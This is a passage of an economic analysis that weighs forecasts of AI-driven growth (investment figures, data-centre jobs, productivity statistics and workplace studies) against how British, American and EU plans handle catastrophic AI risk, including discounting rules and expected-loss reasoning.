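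The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, reported in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, although it was only about 4% of GDP. The economy grew at an annualised rate of about 1.6%, so this investment contributed roughly 1.5 points. A category's contribution to growth is approximately its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so one that makes up 4% of GDP and grows at an annualised 32% contributes about 1.3 points.

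Furman's categories include ordinary office computers and accounting software as well as AI, but leave out data-centre buildings. They also include imported equipment. If half of the spending behind the Council's 1.3 points went to imports that grew at the same pace, the contribution to American production would be 0.65 points. If three quarters went to such imports, it would be about 0.3 points.

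Economists who subtracted imports got results in or below this range. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners put the net contribution at 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points over the first three quarters of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, judged in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025. Neither estimate covers exactly the Council's six months, and the import share is uncertain because customs records don't show which servers will run AI. But both suggest that a large part of the spending raised output in other countries. The economy of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, grew by more than 7% that year.

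Even the net figure does not show how much smaller the economy would have been without the boom. Data centres compete with other users for electricians, electricity and credit. Furman's very rough guess was that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up about half of the lost growth. The net figure could also understate the boom's effect, since rising technology shares made many Americans wealthier and probably encouraged them to spend more.

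The 1.3-point figure is a reasonable sign of how fast companies were building, if it measures gross spending. It is probably at least double what AI added to American production.

### Jobs in construction and in operation

Building a data centre takes many more people than running one. The British government did not say how many of the 13,250 jobs it announced were in construction and how many were permanent. Subtracting Vantage's 11,500 and Kyndryl's 1,000 leaves about 750 for Nscale, while Ingham puts the permanent jobs expected at Loughton at 250. The other 500 or so would have to be construction jobs or jobs at other sites.

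At Loughton's ratio of 125 permanent jobs per £1 billion, Vantage's £12 billion would create about 1,500, well short of the 11,500 promised. This is only a rough check, because large campuses may need more or fewer people per pound, but it suggests that most of the jobs would be in construction or at suppliers. Data Centre Review's *Google’s latest UK data centre gains planning approval, despite local opposition* reports that Google's campus at North Weald, in the same Essex district as Loughton, should create up to 780 local jobs, of which up to 200 would be direct.

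When Trump presented Stargate, he said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that about 1,500 people were building the site in Abilene, Texas, and that roughly 100 would work there full time once it was finished.

Construction jobs are often well paid but temporary, so economists often count them in job-years. Employing 500 builders for two years provides 1,000 job-years, the same as employing 50 permanent staff for 20 years. Not all of these construction jobs are additional to the economy, because in a country short of electricians, one who is wiring a data centre is unavailable to wire houses or hospitals.

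A data centre, like a power station, can be valuable even if it employs few permanent staff. A data centre's economic value depends on what customers do with the computing power, and for many uses those customers can be far away. A British company can rent capacity in Norway, where Nscale is still building for Microsoft, and gain as much in productivity as it would from a site in Essex, but the building work, permanent jobs and local tax revenue would go to Norway.

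## What productivity statistics and workplace studies show so far

If firms use their new computing power well, output per hour should eventually grow faster. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist said that AI was not yet visible in the aggregate data, and figures published since don't clearly change that. Studies of individual workplaces often find that AI saves a lot of time on particular tasks.

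### American growth since 2019

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the second quarter, BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) gives a year-over-year increase of 2.2%, with output up 2.5% and hours up 0.2%.

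News reports often lead with a higher number. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months, which would amount to 3.6% over a year at the same pace. Quarterly growth varies too much for a single quarter to show a trend. The annualised rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2.1% annual increase also compares the latest quarter with an unusually strong one.

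In March 2026, BLS calculated that productivity had grown by 2.2% a year over the business cycle that began at the end of 2019, compared with about 1.5% a year in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The 0.7-percentage-point difference happens to equal Goldman Sachs's estimate of what AI will add. But about half of the current cycle's six years had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the cycle's average. It was also far below what the highest estimates imply. Even Aldasoro's lower figure, 1.8 points a year, would raise growth from the old 1.5% to more than 3%.

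BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth from 2.0% to 2.2% after finding that Americans worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first thought. Its estimate of output stayed the same. The revision of 0.2 percentage points a year is as large as AI's peak contribution in Arnon's projection, so an effect of that size could easily go undetected among ordinary revisions.

### A better year in Britain, measured in a new way

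Britain's statistical office, the ONS, reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Output per worker rose by 2.0%, its strongest growth since early 2018 outside the pandemic.

These numbers do not confirm the government's first headline figure, although 2.5% is exactly 1.5 points above the average annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024, which was 1.0%. Annual growth was only 1.5% to 1.7% in the three preceding quarters and has averaged about 1.2% since 2019. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour rose 4.1% on the year but output per worker rose only 1.6%, so most of that apparent surge came from a fall in measured hours per worker.

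The 1.0% is also a new estimate. Until September 2026 the ONS put growth between 2010 and 2024 at 0.4% a year, relying on the hours that people reported in a household survey. It now starts from usual hours and adjusts for holidays, sickness and other absences. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) explains that most of the difference comes from counting more annual leave. Counting fewer hours for the same output raises measured productivity, but it did not make anybody richer. Output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level on the new method, compared with 3.4% on the old one. The ONS still labels its productivity figures "in development" and advises users to look at longer trends.

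Part of Britain's recent productivity gain also comes from people working less. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*, which appeared before the new method, argued that productivity had improved because labour input stopped growing, while output was rising more slowly than in the late 2010s. On that view, Britain had not become more capable. AI could still have contributed, because firms that used it to do the same work with fewer people would produce the same pattern. However, average hours per job have been falling since 1997, long before generative AI.

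### What Britain's official forecasters assume

In July 2025 the OBR classed AI's effect on productivity as uncertain, which prompted a parliamentary question to the Treasury, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That November the OBR cut its productivity forecast. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* puts the new forecast at 0.7% growth in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030. The OBR thought AI might eventually add 0.8 points, but Bloomberg noted that most of this would come too late for the current Labour government.

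In the OBR's central forecast as of October 2026, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, and total productivity growth reaches 1.1% in 2031. In 2026 ministers were citing a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points from AI, the bottom of which is twice the OBR's figure. The OBR's 1.1% for all productivity growth is also lower than the 1.5 points that AI alone was supposed to add in the January 2025 press release.

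The choice of productivity growth forecast matters for taxes and spending. The OBR estimated that annual government borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it grew half a point slower.

The forecasters also looked for signs of AI in data on individual industries. They expected productivity to accelerate first in industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. The table shows average annual growth in output per worker for six of the industries they examined.

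| Industry | 2016–2019 | Early 2022 to third quarter of 2024 | End of 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and communications | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Professional and scientific services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | −2.0% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |
| Administrative and support services | 1.2% | 2.7% | −1.3% |

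The first two rows fit the AI explanation. But growth in hotels and restaurants sped up by 2.1 points compared with the years before the pandemic, slightly more than in IT and communications, even though chatbots can't do physical work such as serving tables. Growth slowed in finance, where much of the work is well suited to AI. The last column covers only about a year and a half, and the OBR warns that industry data over short periods can be highly volatile.

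Productivity growth was weaker in the euro area, where output per hour in the third quarter of 2025 was 0.6% higher than a year before, compared with 0.9% in the EU, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.3% and employment up by 0.2%*. The IMF team's estimate for Europe, a 1% gain over five years, would be almost impossible to detect in such figures. Implement's estimate of 8% over ten years should eventually be visible, since an extra 0.8 points a year would more than double the euro area's productivity growth. But Implement assumes slow adoption at first, so data from 2025 can't refute its estimate.

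### What happens when workers get AI

Some of the largest measured gains come from jobs that consist of many similar tasks. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained about twice as much, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

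Software developers have taken part in the most randomised trials. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined three of these trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who received an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, although the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The researchers counted the pieces of code that developers submitted, which is an imperfect measure of useful software.

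A July 2025 study by METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

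In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up to its first study. Developers from the first study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, as they no longer wanted to work without AI. The data therefore likely excluded the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. The first study is still good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, but it is no longer a guide to how much current tools help programmers.

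In ordinary office work, saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more output. Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, ran a six-month trial with 7,137 employees of 66 firms, randomly choosing who would get an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. By the second half of the trial, those who used it were spending two hours less on email each week and working less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work that people did. Having an evening free of email benefits employees, but productivity statistics don't capture that benefit if a salaried employee's recorded hours stay the same.

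Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Up to 2024, AI had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1%. AI also created work. For example, some teachers now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework.

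Findings vary more among studies of whole firms. Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues examined about 12,000 European firms and concluded that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, mostly in medium-sized and large companies. Productive firms tend to adopt new technology first, so the team used adoption by similar American firms to isolate AI's effect on productivity. But Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80% said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

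Nearly all these results come from tools that are now at least one generation old. The customer support workers used a model from 2020, and the Danish data end before companies could buy AI agents that work unsupervised for hours.

### From saved hours to national output

Most of the gap between the workplace results and the national ones comes from averaging the gains across all workers and spreading them over the years since the technology appeared. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from an American survey in late 2024 that people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. This is the total saving since the technology appeared, so even if people had spent every saved hour on equally productive work, it would have added well under a percentage point a year to growth.

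Adoption has since grown from a low level. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses told the ONS that they used at least one kind of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. This figure counts firms that only use a chatbot to draft marketing posts as well as firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI.

Saving time at one stage of a job can move the backlog to the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These figures are self-reported, and METR's study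 of developers shows how far off such reports can be. Google also sells AI, though a seller would not be tempted to invent a growing backlog.

Suppose a project takes a scientist 10 hours of analysis and 30 hours of laboratory tests, and AI halves the analysis time. The project now takes 35 hours instead of 40, so the scientist can finish 14% more projects. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the gain would be only 33%. If the laboratory was already fully booked, the number of finished projects would not rise until it added equipment or technicians.

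Rearranging work around a new technology takes longer than buying it. The economic historian Paul David described how this delayed the gains from electricity. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and more than half by 1919. Manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

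Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to almost 3% a year, and fell back after about 2004.

Productivity can fall during such a delay. If a firm has 5 of its 100 employees spend a year redesigning processes and training colleagues, it pays 100 people for the output of 95. The new processes are a kind of investment, but national accounts mostly leave them out. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is too low while firms build this hidden capital and too high later, when they use it. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in American census data that manufacturers that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, especially the older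 ones, and gained only later.

None of this proves that a large gain is coming. Many technologies that were disappointing in their early years stayed that way. AI might also spread faster than electric motors did, and METR's results changed within a few months, which shows how quickly evidence about AI can go out of date.

### What would confirm or refute the forecasts

How soon anyone can test a forecast depends on how large an effect it predicts. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from its trend by about one percentage point, roughly the American experience before the pandemic. Random variation in the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of years, and a change in the trend stands out when it is about twice that variation:

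*years needed ≈ (2 ÷ change in growth, in percentage points)²*

A lasting increase of 1.5 points would show up in about two years, one of 0.7 points in about eight, and one of 0.2 points in a hundred. These are minimum times, because the formula assumes that economists know the old trend exactly and that the whole increase arrives at once.

The British government's original figure can therefore be tested. Added to the 1.0% trend, an extra 1.5 points means growth of about 2.5% a year, so growth like that of the third quarter of 2026 would have to become normal. The claim covers about a decade, which leaves limited room for a slow start. If AI had added nothing by the end of 2029, it would have to add 3 points a year from 2030 to 2034 to reach the same average. The newer British range has a deadline of 2030.

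Attributing faster growth to AI would also require total factor productivity (TFP) to accelerate, because data-centre construction can raise output per worker through extra capital. Productivity should also rise most in the industries and firms that use AI most, in several countries, with output growing and not just hours falling. The ONS plans to publish industry figures using its new method in March 2027, which will show whether the acceleration in information technology and professional services also appears in output per hour.

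Weak growth counts against the forecasts only if firms are really using AI. If British adoption doubled again in two years, as it did between 2024 and 2026, about 60% of businesses would be using it by late 2028. If most large firms in Britain and America relied on AI for their main work by 2030, and TFP in both countries still grew no faster than in the 2010s, slow adoption would no longer explain the weak growth well. Estimates of 0.7 points a year or more would then look wrong for this decade. The OBR's 0.2 points could still be right, but economists would have to look for evidence of it in the records of individual firms.

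## Whether governments set catastrophic-risk costs against the gains

A full case for faster AI adoption weighs forecast growth against the damage AI might do. That damage includes catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death, irreversible loss of human control or human extinction. Economists usually compare such a risk with a gain by calculating an expected loss, the probability of the event multiplied by its cost. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 trillion is an expected loss of £1 billion. The British, American and EU plans of 2025 do not give a probability, a cost or an expected loss for an AI catastrophe.

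### Where the documents mention severe risks

Most of the documents mention serious risks and propose ways to reduce them, but this doesn't show how the risks compare with the gains. The last column of the table therefore lists whatever comes closest to an estimate of what the risks would cost.

| Document | Severe risks mentioned | Proposed response | Closest thing to a costing |
|---|---|---|---|
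| Clifford's plan, January 2025 | "the most significant risks", without a list | a larger AI Safety Institute, clarity on rules for the most powerful models | state liability for trial licences, no amount given |
| Government response to Clifford, January 2025 | "critical risks" from the next generation of models | consultation on a new law | safety funding, left to later spending reviews |
| AGORA's copy of the US plan, July 2025 | cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical services | testing, research on control, screening of DNA orders | none |
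| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | none; artificial general intelligence (AGI) set aside | none | none for harm |
| European Commission's AI Continent plan, April 2025 | safety and fundamental rights, covered by the AI Act | easier compliance with the Act | none |

Only one proposal in the British plan would make taxpayers pay for harm. Clifford suggested that the central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could take on liability for all risks related to its trial licences, including harm to people from products tested under them. He wanted to begin with specific applications at small scale, which would limit the claims, but he did not estimate how large they might be.

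Ministers promised to consult by spring 2025 on a law to protect the country from the critical risks of the most powerful AI models, but they missed that deadline. A bill would normally have needed an impact assessment, so the delay removed the most likely occasion for an official estimate of what those risks could cost.

The American plan has the most specific list of dangers and proposes a new rule against one of them, that AI could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. The rule would require every institution that receives federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and check the customer, and the plan calls for enforcement rather than voluntary promises. The administration thus judged this rule worth its cost while it was repealing others, but it published no estimate of the cost or the risk.

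The same officials proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but justified it mainly by the defence and national security uses it would allow. They did not discuss what would happen if people lost control of an advanced system. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes the plan as focused largely on near-term actions, which may partly explain the omission.

The Council of Economic Advisers excluded AGI from the scope of its paper but still quoted Hanson's figure of 45% annual growth, which assumes AGI. The paper therefore presents a possible gain from AGI but none of the possible losses.

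The European Commission expected the next generation of models to move towards AGI "matching human capabilities" and wanted gigafactories so that Europe could train such models itself. It relied on the AI Act to keep AI safe, but its chapter on the Act is mostly about helping companies comply. The Commission did not discuss what could go wrong if Europe succeeded in building AGI.

### The asymmetric bet

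Clifford's "asymmetric bet" comes closest among these plans to weighing gains against dangers. Clifford judged that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue, but argued that even if progress slows, the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" seem much greater than the risks from doing the opposite.

Clifford did not write out the outcomes in full, but the argument seems to compare these four:

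| | Progress slows | Progress continues |
|---|---|---|
| Britain invests heavily | large benefits, some wasted money | a share of the gains and of the decisions |
| Britain invests little | smaller benefits, money saved | dependence on other countries |

The conclusion is reasonable if these are the only outcomes, because heavy investment can at worst waste money, while light investment can leave the country dependent on others for a long time. The argument also assumes that a latecomer can't easily catch up, which is plausible for a country that wants to build advanced AI but less so for one that wants to use it. In Implement's scenario of delayed adoption, for example, the EU gets the same gain five years later.

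Catastrophe is not among the four outcomes. Whether adding it changes the conclusion depends on how British investment affects its probability. If Britain's choice makes no difference, the expected loss is the same in both rows and cancels out, so the bet is as good as before. If investment makes catastrophe less likely, the bet gets better. Clifford had an argument for this case, which is that the countries that build AI will influence how it works, "including their approach to safety". But if investment makes catastrophe more likely, the bet pays only when

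*gain from the policy > increase in the probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe*

This example assumes that the plan's measures are worth £50 billion to Britain over their lifetime, after costs. The figure is invented because nobody has estimated the real one. British transport officials value preventing one death at a little over £2 million. At £2 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 1% of the population, about 690,000 people, would cost £1.4 trillion. The plan would still be worthwhile unless it raised the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 3.6 percentage points, which is hard to imagine. If the catastrophe killed everybody in Britain, the loss would be £138 trillion, and an increase of 0.036 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,800, would cancel the gain.

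Officials use the £2 million figure for small risks to individuals, so multiplying it by an entire population is crude. Academic models that put a monetary value on catastrophe use more careful methods. Even so, the calculation shows that the gains outweigh the costs of moderate disasters, but that very small changes in the risk of extinction can alter the result. Clifford's argument does not cover increases or decreases that small.

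Most of the 50 recommendations would pass this test easily. Scholarships, public datasets and help for teachers with marking seem unlikely to increase the risk of a global catastrophe. The test matters mainly for the last recommendation, a state unit to create British "national champions" at the frontier of AI, and perhaps for licences that override safety rules. Another frontier developer could intensify the race between companies, or it could give a country with a strong safety institute more influence over that race. Clifford assumed the second effect without offering evidence.

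The two kinds of loss also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The owner of an unneeded data centre can sell it, and a government that invested too little can invest more later, at a price, but nobody can recover from extinction. In the plan's conclusion, Clifford asks the government to "absorb some risk". He seems to mean the risk that pilots fail and investments lose money, and a government can take many risks of that kind.

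### What British appraisal rules require

Under the Green Book, HM Treasury expects officials to include three kinds of risk cost when they compare options: the damage if something goes wrong, the cost of putting it right, and the cost of preventing it. They should express costs in pounds where possible, in other numbers where not, and in words as a last resort. The Treasury gives national security as an example of something officials generally can't price. Under these rules, officials could have described an AI catastrophe without pricing it, but they would have had to include it if it was significant.

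The Treasury also has a method for considering a large danger without settling its probability. Officials who appraise a project that runs to 2040 or beyond must consider at least two climate scenarios, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. The Green Book has no similar scenarios for AI. Other appraisal rules would make a distant or global catastrophe count for less. The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, so later harm is normally left out. Social value means value to UK residents, who make up less than 1% of the world's population.

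British officials do already use a number for catastrophe, though it has nothing to do with AI in particular. It is part of the discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds the rate from three parts:

*3.5% = 0.5% for impatience + 1.0% for catastrophic risk + 2.0% for rising incomes*

The 1.0% is an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy, so it is not purely an estimate of how often disasters happen. Without the 1.0%, a benefit 30 years away would be worth about a third more today.

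This allowance covers catastrophes that could happen to a project, but not the risk that the project itself could cause one. Every option gets the same 1.0%, so the allowance does not put a proposal at a disadvantage for making a disaster more likely. It also reduces the value of preventing a disaster decades from now, because officials discount that benefit too.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which the Treasury commissioned, the economists Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the current allowance and lowering the basic rate by half a percentage point to reflect rare disasters. They argue that people who face a small chance of becoming much poorer have good reason to save, so the possibility of disaster should make future benefits count for more. They propose a rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe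 shocks.

The choice of discount rate makes a large difference to the value of distant benefits. Preventing £1 billion of damage in 30 years is worth £356 million today at the current rate of 3.5%, £412 million at 3% and £640 million at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism as examples of projects whose benefits come when the economy is doing badly. Work to prevent an AI disaster seems to qualify too, provided the Treasury accepts that its benefits would also come at such times. They advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on a standard schedule of rates for the largest, "transformational" projects, and recommend explicitly analysing the effects on welfare, in as much detail as the project warrants. Their report is independent and does not commit the Treasury.

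### Whether strategy documents fall under the rules

A strategy such as Clifford's doesn't need a Green Book appraisal. The rules are mandatory for proposals involving significant public spending, and departments should also use them in the impact assessments that accompany regulations. HM Treasury defines a policy as a "statement of intent", which officials then carry out through programmes and projects. Ministers needed a business case for the supercomputer they promised in their response to Clifford, for example, but not for the decision to put growth first. Clifford's plan appeared under the 2022 edition of the Green Book, which had the same discount rate and a similar approach to risk.

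The rules would also have excluded the growth figures. HM Treasury tells officials not to count changes in GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy noticeably and nobody can measure the difference reliably. Officials may still cite GDP estimates in the reasons for a proposal, so the £47 billion a year could appear in a press release or in the introduction to a business case, but they could not have counted it as a benefit of any particular measure.

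American agencies follow Circular A-4, the budget office's guide to analysing major regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in November 2023, but Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version on 31 January 2025. Under that version, agencies should estimate probabilities where they can, and must formally analyse uncertainty for rules with effects of more than $1 billion a year. They should generally assume that society is risk-neutral, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. If they can't put a number on a cost, they can work out how large it would have to be to cancel the net benefits, much like a switching value in Britain.

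The circular applies to repealing rules as well as making them. An agency that followed the Action Plan and repealed a major safety rule would have to consider the protection that people would lose. But the Action Plan is not a regulation, so nobody had to analyse it this way. The order that restored the 2003 circular also required agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one, and it limited the total cost of new rules regardless of their benefits. The White House cites this order as a basis for its search for rules that hinder AI.

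The Commission's Better Regulation guidelines require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and officials have a real choice between options. Under the accompanying handbook, officials should consider how likely a danger is and how severe it would be. Where the science is unsettled, the handbook refers them to the precautionary principle, which lets the EU act before it has full proof of harm. A communication that sets out intentions, such as the AI Continent Action Plan, normally needs no impact assessment.

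None of the three governments therefore broke its own rules by publishing a strategy without estimating what a catastrophe would cost. The rules apply to individual measures, most of which are too small to visibly affect catastrophic risk. The general direction of policy might visibly affect it, but none of the governments formally appraises that direction.

### What the AI Act's impact assessment counted

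The EU had analysed harm from AI more formally four years before these plans, in the *Impact Assessment* (2021) that accompanied the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The executive summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, defines the problem as new risks to safety, security and fundamental rights. The Commission had in mind harms such as unsafe machinery and discrimination by software that screens job applicants, not a model that escapes human control.

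The Commission estimated that the supplier of a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. It expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies had produced a higher estimate, which DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported as 17% of total AI investment costs.

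The draft gave no such figures for the benefits. An annex to the opinion of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, reproduces a table of benefits from the draft. The first entry, "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights", is listed as "Not quantifiable".

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, later used the cost data to claim that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies objected that its 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems at firms that had none of the required safeguards in place. Supporters of the Act could dispute the total, but they had no comparable figure for the harm the Act would prevent.

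The Commission could have estimated how much harm the rules would need to prevent to cover their cost, without pricing every harm. If compliance and checks cost a supplier €9,000 to €14,500 per system, the rules break even once they prevent that much damage per system on average. If a life is valued at €3 million, a figure chosen for illustration, preventing one death would cover these costs for roughly 200 to 330 systems. Readers could then have judged whether the rules were likely to prevent deaths or equivalent harms at that rate.

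The 2021 assessment could not have covered the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, because Parliament and the member states added those duties while negotiating the law. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet them. It covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words. The Commission expects developers to make this kind of estimate for their models but has not published one for its own policy.

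### Official risk assessments since then

Governments have studied catastrophic AI risk since 2021, but they do not appear to have put a monetary cost on it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes experts as deeply divided on how likely a loss of control is. Neither its first edition (January 2025) nor its second (February 2026) gives its own probability or any cost. In the United States, RAND researchers assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, as Congress had required. They covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but did not estimate the likelihood of the AI risk numerically.

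British officials estimate the likelihood and impact of other catastrophes in the National Risk Register. It gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance within five years and places it in the highest category of impact, which means more than 1,000 deaths or economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds. In 2023 the register listed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over a long time, and did not score chronic risks.

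Nothing published in 2026 fills the gap. The Council of Economic Advisers surveyed the gains in January, and Freeman and Groom examined in June how to value protection against disasters in general. As of early December, none of the three governments appears to have published an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost.

### The case for leaving catastrophe out

Defenders of the plans can reply that the probabilities are too uncertain to use. Forecasters can base estimates of pandemic risk on past pandemics, but no AI catastrophe has happened. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records and 3% among AI specialists. Using the crude £138 trillion figure above, the expected loss to Britain would be about £0.5 trillion on the first estimate and £4.1 trillion on the second.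 A Treasury official could reasonably object that the result depends mostly on whose guess is used, and that any loss this large would outweigh everything else in an appraisal.

That is a good argument against publishing a single number, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, because the growth estimates are uncertain too. The Council of Economic Advisers published estimates ranging from 1% to more than 45% and left readers to judge them. Officials could have published a range for catastrophic risk as well, or used a switching value, which doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute costs about £66 million a year. If a catastrophe that killed 1% of the population would cost £1.4 trillion, the institute pays for itself by reducing the annual chance of one by about one in 21,000. People could then debate whether it achieves that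 specific reduction.

A second reply is that governments dealt with safety elsewhere. Britain funds the institute, the White House proposed a research programme on AI control, and the EU has a law. Governments often handle grave dangers this way. For example, they set safety standards for nuclear power stations and let companies decide whether a station is worth building. A growth plan can then leave out catastrophic risk because another part of government keeps it acceptably low.

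The argument for leaving catastrophic risk to another part of government holds if that part has enough money and power, but a growth plan doesn't show whether it does. In January 2025 Britain had no law that let the AI Safety Institute block a dangerous model, and ministers had only promised to consult on one. The argument is stronger in the EU, which had binding duties for the most powerful models, although enforcement had not begun. It is weakest when the growth plan itself changes the safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, for example, would delay the rules for high-risk systems, so the same decision would produce both the savings and the loss of protection.

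The third reply is that one country's restraint may hardly change the global risk. If Britain built no advanced AI, American and Chinese companies would carry on, and the British would face almost the same danger with less income and influence. This is probably the best defence of Clifford's bet. It is much less convincing for the United States, where most of the leading developers work and federal policy can affect what they build. Even for Britain, it doesn't rule out cooperation, because countries may achieve more through a joint agreement than alone. Each country has too little reason to fund such efforts if its officials count only benefits to their own residents, which is the Green Book's guidance for British officials.

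The reasoning in this third reply also applies to the gains. The headline growth figures are gross effects, and no government estimated how much its own plan would add. If AI will advance at nearly the same speed whatever Britain does, British policy causes only a small part of both the risk and the £47 billion a year in gains.

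## What economic models find when catastrophe is included

Academic economists have used simplified models to weigh AI's economic gains against the risk of catastrophe, a comparison that governments left out. They assume a probability of catastrophe and calculate how large a risk would be worth taking for a particular gain. The answer depends heavily on how much well-off people value becoming richer.

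### Ten per cent growth and a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year of using it also brings a fixed chance that everyone dies. Society decides how many years to run the AI and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption for good. Another year is worthwhile as long as

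*extra growth > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life*

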